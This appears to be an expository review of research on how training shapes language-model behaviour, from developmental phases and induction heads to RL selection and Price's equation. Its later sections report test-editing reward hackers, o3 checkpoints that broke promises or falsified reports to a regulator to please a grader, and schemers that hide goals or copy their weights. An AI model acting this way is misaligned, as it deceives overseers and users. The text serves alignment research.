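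This result is unusually broad for a law about training. The comparison of architectures comes close to isolating the effect of architecture, since the data, their order and the tokenization stayed the same. But the law predicts only the order of the phases, not their timing. Larger Pythia models entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, while the larger GPT-2 model entered them later than the smaller one. The number of tokens predicted the timing no better than the number of steps. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with 130 and 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

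Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may itself be the decisive cause of the phases. They found the same order of phases each time they varied architecture, data and size, but this evidence is indirect because all their models had the same objective.

The study tested only base models, and only on predicting words in web sentences, so its regression cannot show how often an assistant will invent a citation, refuse a request or abandon a correct answer. Naboulsi found far more fabrication in post-trained models than in base models, which no account of pretraining alone could predict. But the regression does help to explain one trait of finished models. Even late in training, the models in the study give frequent words more probability than the 5-grams warrant. This fits the finding by McCoy and colleagues that GPT-4 and o1 decode a cipher more accurately when the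 answer is probable text.

### Induction heads

N-gram counts describe a model's output, but in other developmental work, researchers look for the internal parts that produce a new ability. The best-known case is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied in 34 transformers.

An attention head is a component of a transformer that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If an article mentions "Ilse Varga" once and later contains "Ilse", the head raises the probability of "Varga", even if the name never appeared in training. This takes two heads in different layers, so a model with a single layer cannot do it. The head in the earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Varga" is marked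 as following "Ilse". The induction head, in a later layer, searches for a token marked as following "Ilse", finds "Varga" and copies it.

Olsson and colleagues investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more of a text. They measured it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. If the loss falls from 2.9 on the 50th token to 2.5 on the 500th, the score is −0.4, and a more negative score means more in-context learning. In every model with at least two layers, most of this ability appeared within a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump there. The window did not match any scheduled change in the learning rate.

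Timing alone doesn't rule out that something else caused both changes, so the researchers altered the architecture to let induction heads form at a different point in training. The jump in in-context learning moved with them. In small models, they also disabled individual heads after training, and removing the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They consider the causal evidence strong for small attention-only models. For large models, their evidence is mainly correlational, and they describe the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as a hypothesis.

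Later work has described this development more precisely. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a minimal version of the task in a modified transformer. They found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make it take about four times as long. It is rare to have a formula that relates a feature of the training regime to when a trait appears. However, the setting was deliberately simplified, and real training text contains many other patterns that could speed up or slow down the process.

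The link between induction heads and in-context learning has also become more complicated. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested small transformers by cutting the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output. At the end of training, this lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. At earlier checkpoints, the same heads had directly helped reduce the loss. The model had therefore replaced one method with another, and studying only the final weights would have missed the first. In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues cite further results that weaken the link in large models. In-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training, and a model relies less on induction heads for a task once it has stored that task in its weights.

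### Delaying a precursor

The most direct way to test a developmental explanation is to interfere with the precursor during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) did this with grammar in BERT, which is trained to fill in hidden words rather than predict the next one.

In "She builds ugly nests", the words "builds" and "ugly" are grammatically linked to "nests". Some attention heads in BERT come to focus on such links, and Chen and colleagues call this tendency syntactic attention structure. They tracked it in three runs with different seeds, together with accuracy on BLiMP. To locate a sudden change in a measure *f*, they looked for the step *t* that maximizes

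[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. If accuracy at successive checkpoints is 50%, 51%, 52%, 70% and 74%, the formula picks the checkpoint at 52%, because the gain after it is 17 points larger than the gain before it.

The loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention appeared at the start of this period, and grammatical accuracy jumped shortly afterward. The researchers found the same sequence when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy, and when they plotted the changes against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps, so the scoring method and time scale probably didn't produce the jumps.

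They then added a term to the training loss that penalized or rewarded attention to grammatically linked words, which let them suppress or encourage the structure.

| Change to syntactic attention | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewarded throughout | Faster improvement early on, but a worse model later |
| Penalized throughout | Complex grammatical ability did not emerge, and the model was worse in the long run |
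| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | A better model at 100,000 steps, with no significant advantage after longer training |
| Penalized beyond about 6,000 steps, then released | A worse model, in which syntactic attention remained blocked |

The second row supports the claim that syntactic attention is necessary for learning complex grammar. The other rows show that its timing also matters. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears at around 6,000 steps if nothing blocks it. Delaying syntactic attention briefly lets the model benefit from both strategies, but a long delay lets the other strategy take over permanently.

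The researchers saw the importance of syntactic attention only when they removed it. Comparing finished models would not have revealed it. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability, presumably because every run had enough.

The experiment still may not fully meet Woodward's standard, which requires an intervention to affect the outcome only through the chosen variable. Grammatically linked words are often linked in meaning too, so the penalty may have blocked more than syntax. The good result after a short penalty shows that a short penalty does no lasting damage, but it doesn't show what a permanent one does. The experiment also tested only a grammatical ability, in a model that nobody uses as a chatbot. It demonstrates a method for testing developmental claims, but researchers would have to apply that method separately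 to dispositions such as refusal.

### Forecasts from early checkpoints

If traits develop in a regular order, an early checkpoint should help predict the finished model. Memorization is a demanding test of this because developers want to know in advance which specific private or copyrighted passages a model will reproduce. In a 2023 study, Biderman and colleagues posed the problem of predicting which sequences a large model will memorize from a dataset in a fixed order, without training that model to the end.

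The study based its forecasts on either smaller, fully trained models or early checkpoints of the large model. The checkpoints gave better forecasts, which supports the developmental view, since a model's own history was more informative than the final state of a smaller relative. But the researchers concluded that the forecasts were not good enough, and Biderman and colleagues still list the question as open.

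The tendency to memorize changes during training. Models memorize new sequences most readily about 10% to 20% of the way through, although they have more unused capacity before that. They gradually forget early passages that do not appear again, and measures of memorization rise sharply near the end. The final model may be unable to reproduce some passages that an earlier checkpoint could, and may reproduce others that the checkpoint had not yet been trained on.

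Some patterns in a model's behavior appear only later in training. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined whether Pythia models do better on questions whose key terms are common in the training data. They found no such correlation up to step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. After that, it emerged in models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, but smaller models mostly never showed it. Someone who extrapolated from a checkpoint at 40%, or from a small finished model, would have predicted that term frequency does not matter. To forecast such a pattern, a researcher needs a theory of what triggers it, because early checkpoints show no trend to extrapolate.

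### How far the comparison with biology goes

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) takes the biological comparison further than most. Embryologists record which genes are active in each cell and watch groups of cells separate into organs. Wang and colleagues treat each token in its context as a cell, and measure how each one depends on each attention head in a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 heads.

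The measure, called susceptibility, comes from statistical physics. In effect, it measures whether, across many small random changes to one head's weights, the changes that harm the model's predictions in general also harm its prediction of this token. If they do, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. If they make the token more probable, the susceptibility is positive, which suggests that the head normally suppresses it. Each token therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and a program called UMAP uses them to place the token on a flat map where tokens with similar values lie close together.

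At the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape with bands for different kinds of token, such as word endings, digits and brackets. Wang and colleagues call this arrangement a body plan. Most of it is missing at step 900. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the shape thickens as tokens that continue a repeated pattern move away from the rest. The model's induction heads finish forming in the same period. The method thus recovers a structure researchers already knew about.

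It also showed a new structure, a "spacing fin", which formed when spaces that follow other spaces split off from the main body and later rejoined it. Tokens further out along the fin have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model counts spaces, although the researchers do not yet know how. They trained four copies with different seeds and found much the same body plan in each, even though the heads that did the same work differed between copies.

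A picture like this can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it. UMAP distorts large distances, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about the overall shape. They also suspect that the fin depends on their tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because their tokenizer treats many spaces as separate tokens. A simple test would be to train the model again with a tokenizer that merges spaces and see whether the fin appears. It is unknown whether the method reveals anything useful in large models.

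A similar order of development does not show that two systems share a mechanism. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* for studies that compare language models with children. A model may acquire words or number skills in roughly the order that children do, perhaps only because any learner picks up easy things first. They argue that such resemblances remain correlations until researchers change the training data, its order or the model's architecture and find that development shifts as the theory predicts. Similarly, transformers, Mamba and RWKV follow a common path through n-grams and come to make similar predictions, but they may compute them differently.

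The order in which a single model learns skills is also weak evidence that one depends on another. If skill B always follows skill A, B may depend on A, or it may take longer to learn. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which models acquired syntactic abilities in a consistent order, yet most of the abilities had been improving in parallel since the start of training.

As in biology, a feature of a finished network can be left over from its development and serve no function. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single category, such as one type of animal, and researchers once hoped that these selective neurons would explain how the networks recognize things. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments showing that selective neurons harm performance, and a later study that traced them to an early phase of training. Their presence in the finished network had looked like evidence of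 a function, and only the training history showed otherwise. This is the strongest kind of case for developmental research because it corrected a mistaken explanation of a finished model.

The comparison is weakest for assistants, because the models in these studies kept one objective throughout training, while an assistant's objective changes during post-training. An order of development that follows from predicting text may not continue after that change. Explaining an assistant's disposition, such as sycophancy, by how it develops therefore also requires checkpoints from post-training and an account of which behaviors the post-training objectives favor.

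## Explaining behavior by what reinforcement learning selects

Suppose a model opens some of its answers with a compliment to the user, and the grader tends to give those answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning will then make compliments more common, even if none of the developers wanted them. This explanation is selection-based because it refers to how the model's outputs vary and which kinds training reinforces. It can leave open when the compliments first appeared and which computations produce them.

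Such an explanation could also apply to the next model if the developer uses a similar reward and the new base model also sometimes gives compliments. Much of the work on selection depends on the second condition, which is easy to overlook.

### The behavioral selection model

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) apply this reasoning to the motives advanced AI systems might have. They present their model mostly as a repackaging of existing ideas. It describes training as selection among cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a network that influence its actions, sometimes only in certain contexts. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the probabilities of the network's actions, across all the contexts where it is active. A researcher could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how the probabilities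 change. Reinforcement learning increases the influence of patterns that led to rewarded actions.

A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions the model expects to bring about some outcome. The outcome can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use words like "want" and "believe" to describe how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, because this helps predict the outputs. They do not claim that the network has a separate part for wanting or believing.

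In the model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to reinforce the pattern. When training would reinforce several patterns equally, other considerations, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, affect which of them it produces.

They illustrate the first component with a causal graph for a coding agent. In each training episode the agent writes code, and its reward is the number of test cases the code passes plus a score from a reward model. Arrows run from the agent's actions to the tests passed and the reward model's score, and from both of these to the reward. Another arrow runs from the reward to influence in deployment, meaning that the patterns responsible for the reward will still shape the agent's behavior when people use it for real work. Further arrows run from this influence to its consequences in the world.

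A researcher judges a pattern by working out which actions it would cause and how much those actions would add to the pattern's own influence. Suppose a task comes with ten tests, one of which is wrong. An agent that wants its code to be correct passes nine, while an agent that wants to pass tests passes all ten, so training reinforces the second agent's motivation more. Even the second agent misses some reward if it ignores the reward model.

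Training does not always reinforce a motivation whose goal correlates with reward. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it edits the file, the reward used in training stays the same, so training does not reinforce the motivation. If it cannot access the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the actual reward, so training reinforces the motivation. Whether training favors this motivation depends on what the agent can do.

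### Three kinds of motivation that fit equally well

On this graph, three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reinforcement. The first is wanting the reward itself, or something else close to the point where selection happens. Mallen and Shlegeris call agents with this motivation fitness-seekers. The best-known example is the reward-seeker, and another is the influence-seeker, which wants its own influence to last. The two would act differently if a developer credibly offered a high reward for doing something harmful. The reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developer would then try to remove the tendency, while the influence-seeker would refuse in order to avoid detection.

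A schemer wants something that it could later use its influence to bring about. For example, a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run needs power, and it must be deployed to get power, so it earns reward as a means to deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris expect most schemers to seek power once deployed, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. They also note that a schemer may risk its deployment, for example by copying its weights out of the company's computers. It would then no longer have maximum fitness.

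The remaining possibility is a kludge, a mixture of narrower motivations that together happen to produce the best-rewarded behavior. The agent might be motivated to pass tests when there are tests and to score well with the reward model when there are none. A kludge can also include fixed habits that have no goal. The agent's behavior in deployment depends entirely on the mixture, and may look much like its behavior in training.

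Mallen and Shlegeris doubt that a patchwork of many narrow motivations would survive varied training. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent without a suitable habit may still work out what would earn reward, and training then strengthens the general motivation that led it to do so. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one narrow motivation for each might be enough.

The motivation that the developer intended belongs on this list only if the reward has no flaws, because an agent that only wants to follow instructions loses reward whenever disobeying them is rewarded more. Developers can correct the reward, or they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the instructions during training to permit what the reward encourages. An agent can then exploit a faulty test and still be following instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says that, partly because of this method,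 fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

A perfect reward-seeker, a perfect schemer and a perfect kludge would behave identically in training. Knowing the reward therefore narrows down how a model behaves under training conditions, but its behavior under other conditions could still be almost anything these motivations allow.

### Implicit priors

Implicit priors include everything other than selection on behavior that affects the outcome. The base model is an important one. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning some exploits that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. These models' behavior stays closer to what they learned from text.

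Other priors conflict with one another. One general motivation may take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of special ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. Very many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which favors schemers. But a schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the reward, and training may favor agents that skip this step. A schemer that only pursues reward throughout training might also lose its original goal through disuse and become a reward-seeker.

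Mallen and Shlegeris compare the whole procedure to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis needs both a reasonable prior probability and a good fit to the evidence. The fittest motivation is therefore not necessarily the most likely. Because they don't quantify their priors, their model lists candidate motivations with reasons for and against each, but does not estimate how often each would occur. It would need numbers to serve as a training-level law.

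### What the behavioral selection model leaves out

In the basic graph, a company trains a model once and then deploys it. In practice, developers test the model, change the training and try again. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions paid too little attention to this iteration. It adds another round of selection, which can work against the reward. A strict reward-seeker is then no longer among the fittest, because a developer can expose it by offering a reward for harmful behavior.

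Developers hope such tests will favor the motivations they intended. But schemers and influence-seekers also have reasons to pass the tests, so iteration may favor them too if developers can't recognize them. Developers who keep adjusting the training until the test results look good may also increase evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Mallen and Shlegeris believe this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

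The graph also assumes that the agent understands its situation. A schemer that mistakes a staged opportunity for a real one will reveal itself, and the developer can then train its goal away. A simple habit has less of this risk because it doesn't depend on judging whether anyone is watching.

Another omission is path dependence. Suppose a model tries to cheat on a test early in training, and the grader catches and penalizes it a few times. The model may never try again, even though subtler cheating would have earned more reward later. The order of events then matters, and a graph of one typical episode can't represent it. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible and accept that their model would then be of little help. A researcher would have to follow the training run step by step, as in developmental work.

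Some influences on a model's motivations may come from outside training. If many copies of a model share a memory, ideas stored there can spread between them. A model could also revise its preferences by reflecting during long chains of reasoning. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the revised preferences might have little to do with what training reinforced. A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where their article appeared, expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful systems. Future AI systems may also do so much of the building of their successors, and shape them so precisely, that selection on behavior explains very little.

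### Price's equation

Population genetics provides a way to quantify selection. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for language models. The population is all the outputs a model might give to a set of prompts, and each training step is a generation.

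Each output has a trait score *s*, which might be 1 if it contains a compliment and 0 if not. The average score *T*, weighted by the probability of each output, is then the trait rate, the share of outputs that contain a compliment. Let ω be an output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If a step raises the probability of an output from 2% to 3%, its ω is 1.5. The change in the trait rate is

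Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E(ω Δ*s*)

The covariance, Cov, measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over the old model's outputs. Multiplying by ω turns old probabilities into new ones, so when no output's own score changes, the new average score is E(ω*s*), and the change in the average is E(ω*s*) − E(*s*). The new probabilities add up to 1, so E(ω) = 1. The change therefore equals E(ω*s*) − E(ω)E(*s*), which is the definition of the covariance of ω and *s*.

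The covariance is called the selection term, and the other part, which covers changes in the scores themselves, is called the transmission term. The transmission term is zero for traits of the text, such as whether a sentence contains a compliment, because the score doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote the sentence. The transmission term can matter when researchers score something inside the network, such as how active a certain feature is, because training may change how the network represents the same idea.

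Reward enters the equation only through ω, in a way that depends on the training method. In the simplest case, a small step of size η multiplies an output's probability by about 1 + η × (reward − average reward). The change in the trait rate is then about η × Cov(reward, *s*), so a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward.

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that doesn't cause the reward, as long as outputs with the trait tend to get more of it. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They compare it to the work of Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

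To test the idea on a language model, the researchers trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt also included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and ran three seeds per condition. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when someone had suggested it, which is a simple form of sycophancy.

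Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, the effect of suggestions at the end of training was close to zero. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time carries no information, so a model gains nothing by following it. The change the researchers calculated from Price's equation was within 3.3 percentage points of the change they measured.

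That agreement shows only that a limited sample of outputs is enough to estimate the terms of Price's equation. The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so no experiment could refute it. The manipulation is more informative. The reward rule was the same in every condition and only the accuracy of the suggestions differed, yet the resulting dispositions were nearly opposite. Changing the accuracy is the kind of intervention on training data that Woodward requires, although the researchers tried it on only one very small model.

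Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model while it trained on school mathematics problems. They froze the layers that produce these features, which made the transmission term zero. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. The features leveled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving. The initial correlations therefore predicted the direction of the change but not how long it would last.

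A researcher can't forecast a training run from the equation alone, because calculating ω requires the next checkpoint, which exists only after the change has happened. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting. A forecast would also need a rule for how ω and the variation among outputs change from one step to the next.

### A toy case

The simplest rule of this kind multiplies the probability of every output by exp(η × reward) at each step, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that outputs with a trait always earn *a* more reward than outputs without it. The odds of the trait, meaning its rate divided by the rate of outputs without it, then grow by a constant factor:

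odds after *n* steps = starting odds × exp(η × *a* × *n*)

A trait that appears in 5% of outputs has odds of 1 to 19. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward advantage of 0.2, each step multiplies the odds by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. The trait appears in 12.5% of outputs after 10 steps and in 28% after 20. It reaches half of all outputs, where the odds are 1 to 1, after about 30 steps (ln(19)/0.1).

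The rate rises slowly at first, by about half a percentage point in the first step. It rises by 2.5 points per step when about half of outputs have the trait, because the covariance is largest then. If the advantage were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the trait would still reach half of outputs, but it would take twice as long. A small flaw in a reward can therefore have a large effect if training continues for long enough.

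A trait that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however large its advantage. A selection-based explanation therefore depends heavily on the base model and the earlier stages of post-training, which supply the variation that reinforcement learning selects from.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines a rule closer to the ones developers use, in which the model has an adjustable score for each possible action and converts the scores to probabilities. On average, each update to a score is proportional to the action's advantage multiplied by its current probability, because the model rarely samples an unlikely action and so rarely learns from it. With two actions and the same step size and advantage as above, raising an action's probability from 5% to 50% takes about 125 steps instead of 30.

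The two rules also differ when two traits earn the same reward. The exponential rule keeps their ratio constant, while under the rule in Geodesic's model, the more common trait receives larger updates and increases its lead as long as some worse option remains. Its early lead may have come from the base model or from a few lucky samples at the start of the run. With small batches and large steps, simulated runs from the same starting point ended up with very different mixtures of equally rewarded actions.

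Geodesic also simulated a choice between doing a coding task properly, which succeeds 80% of the time, and exploiting the tests, which always works. When exploits were rare enough at the start, the simulated model first learned to do the task properly, then drifted toward the exploit with further training. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run would look safe, and only a researcher who knew the reward and how much training remained would expect the change.

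The same mathematics applies to motivations that produce identical behavior in training. Geodesic simulated an aligned and a misaligned pattern that succeeded equally often on the training task but led to different behavior elsewhere. The success rate followed the same curve in every run, while behavior in new situations depended on which pattern had been more common at the start. At least in this simple setting, the implicit priors that Mallen and Shlegeris describe can determine how a model behaves outside training.

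Both toy rules treat the possible outputs as separate items, which they are not in a neural network. All outputs depend on the same weights, so an update from one output changes the probabilities of others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give an approximate formula for this effect:

change in log π(output *i*) ≈ η × *Aⱼ* × (*Uᵢ* · *Uⱼ*)

Here the model has just trained on output *j*, whose reward signal is *Aⱼ*. *Uᵢ* and *Uⱼ* are the directions in which the weights would move to make outputs *i* and *j* more probable. Rewarding output *j* also makes output *i* more probable if these directions mostly agree, and less probable if they mostly oppose each other. For example, if a grader rewards a warm, correct answer that contains no compliment, the update may strengthen a friendly tone in general and make compliments more common.

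Huang and colleagues found effects of this sort in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to math problems. Solutions that used the same method tended to reinforce each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on one another. Price's equation already includes these effects, because ω measures the whole change in an output's probability, whatever the cause. The toy case leaves them out, so it could mispredict how fast a trait spreads, and even whether it spreads or declines.

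### Varied training and general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. Developers usually train a model on many environments, which are sets of tasks with their own ways of scoring answers, and the variety of these environments may be one such pressure. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* (2026), supports the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

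The exponential rule shows why this is plausible. Suppose each rewarded step multiplies a strategy's weight by exp(0.1), and training lasts 100 steps. In a single environment, a trick that works only there and a general strategy are both rewarded 100 times, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the developer spreads the same 100 steps evenly over ten environments, each local trick is rewarded ten times and grows by a factor of about 2.7. The general strategy is still rewarded 100 times and grows by a factor of about 22,000. It would end up more common than each local trick even if it started out 8,000 times rarer.

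This calculation assumes that what a model learns about a general strategy in one environment carries over fully to the others. The advantage shrinks if it carries over only partly. In *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make up for a low starting probability of reasoning about reward. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of these two quantities.

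This prediction is about a feature of the training regime, unlike most of the behavioral selection model. A developer could test it by varying the number of environments while holding computing power fixed, then measuring reward-seeking in the resulting models.

### Reward-seeking in successive checkpoints of o3

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to help its user behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which the model's behavior depends on those beliefs.

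The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because capable models often recognize a prompt like that as a test. The documents never show a model acting on the preference, so the model has no examples of that behavior to imitate.

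A single belief would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes single quotation marks in code and starts to use them, it may have concluded that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers feature *f* and, for example, users prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the study, defines the result as

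grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other party prefers it

If a model uses single quotation marks in 70% of its programs in the first case and 40% in the second, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, since the original model had already favored the grader.

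They then examined four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models the public used. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to whatever its documents described.

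The growth was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but weaker and less certain on two other sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. They considered several other explanations for the overall trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better or reasoning for longer, and concluded that none accounted for it.

Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

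| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A developer who tested the late checkpoint only after it had learned that graders reward honesty would have found it more honest than the early one. The result depended on what the checkpoint had learned about the grader, which is one of the conditions under which a disposition holds. The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

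### What a single run can show

Højmark and colleagues showed that reward-seeking grew during this run, at least on the tasks they used. For each pairing with the grader, they put the probability that the average gap increased at 1.000. That figure accounts for the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of outputs, but not for variation between runs with different seeds. The four checkpoints also come from the same run, so they aren't four independent tests. In the notation of a training-level law, the researchers observed the sum of *f* and *u*(*s*) for a single seed, and the two terms can't be separated using one run.

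Researchers also can't tell from one run which part of the training was responsible. It might have been the amount of reinforcement learning, the mixture of environments or flaws in particular graders. Højmark and colleagues list their reliance on a single run as a limitation, though they think the run indicates how such training affects models more broadly.

Their comparison of reward hackers comes closer to isolating a cause. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks whose tests the models could edit, and both learned to change the tests instead of solving the tasks. For one feature of coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The gap grew much more in gpt-oss-120b, but with only one trained copy of each model, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from chance.

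vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 result by applying the same method to Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This counts against any claim that reinforcement learning always increases reward-seeking. It does not show that the o3 result was an accident, because the two models' training recipes differ in many ways. The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method reliable, and warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the documents or training settings were unsuitable.

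Chance can greatly change the result of reinforcement learning when the reward depends on the model being trained. Zhong (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, 2026) let a small model grade its own answers in 60 runs that started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models all differed somewhat, and some claimed to have feelings while others produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Self-grading probably amplifies early differences, so runs with a fixed grader may vary much less. But someone who saw only one of these runs could easily mistake its result for a general effect of the method.

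### When a model reasons about its own training

Partway through training, some models reason about how they will be graded, which does not fit easily into the comparison with biology. Højmark and colleagues cite early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 that guessed what a grader would check and adapted their answers to it. On tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts.

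A language model's training data may include a great deal about how companies train such models, and the model can use this information during its own training. Biological selection has no close match for this. Belyaev's foxes did not know what he was selecting for and could not act tame just to pass his test. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task. Such reasoning affects selection only if it changes what the model does.

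If a model uses information about its training to choose its answers, Price's equation remains true because it counts outputs regardless of why the model produced them. But forecasting becomes harder. Two models with the same reward and the same starting rate of a trait could develop differently because one has more information about its training and answers accordingly. The reward advantage in the toy case would then not be enough to predict how fast the trait spreads. A training-level law for these models would also have to account for what provides that information, such as the amount of pretraining text that describes reinforcement learning.

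## The case for studying the finished model

A model's training is over by the time anyone uses it, and anyone with access can test the model itself. Many researchers therefore see no need to study the training run to find out how a model behaves. They give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### The weights settle the behavior

A model computes its next-token probabilities from its weights and the text in front of it. Its past affects the result only through the weights. If *W* stands for the weights and *H* for the history of training, then for fixed software and sampling settings

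P(output | prompt, *W*, *H*) = P(output | prompt, *W*)

Two models with identical weights give the same probabilities for every prompt, even if one developer trained for months and the other copied the file.

One problem for explanations by training is that a training-level law predicts an average over random seeds, but users get one model. Only tests of that model can show how far it is from the average. The reward also leaves out information that the finished network contains, since a reward-seeker and a schemer that behave identically in training must have different weights if they will ever behave differently on the same prompt.

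Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the algorithms inside a network. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he described the field as, to a first approximation, "entirely about looking at the final network", and compared it to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form. He thinks it matters more to find out whether a specific system is doing good or bad things than to solve general puzzles about deep learning. He also thinks the finished network can be the best place to start even for studying training. In his work on grokking, where a network suddenly begins to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples, he first worked out what the final network computed, which made it easy to see what had happened during training.

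Nanda conceded that some parts of a network might make sense only as leftovers from early training, though he knew of no concrete example. The selective neurons that Biderman and colleagues describe appear to be an example.

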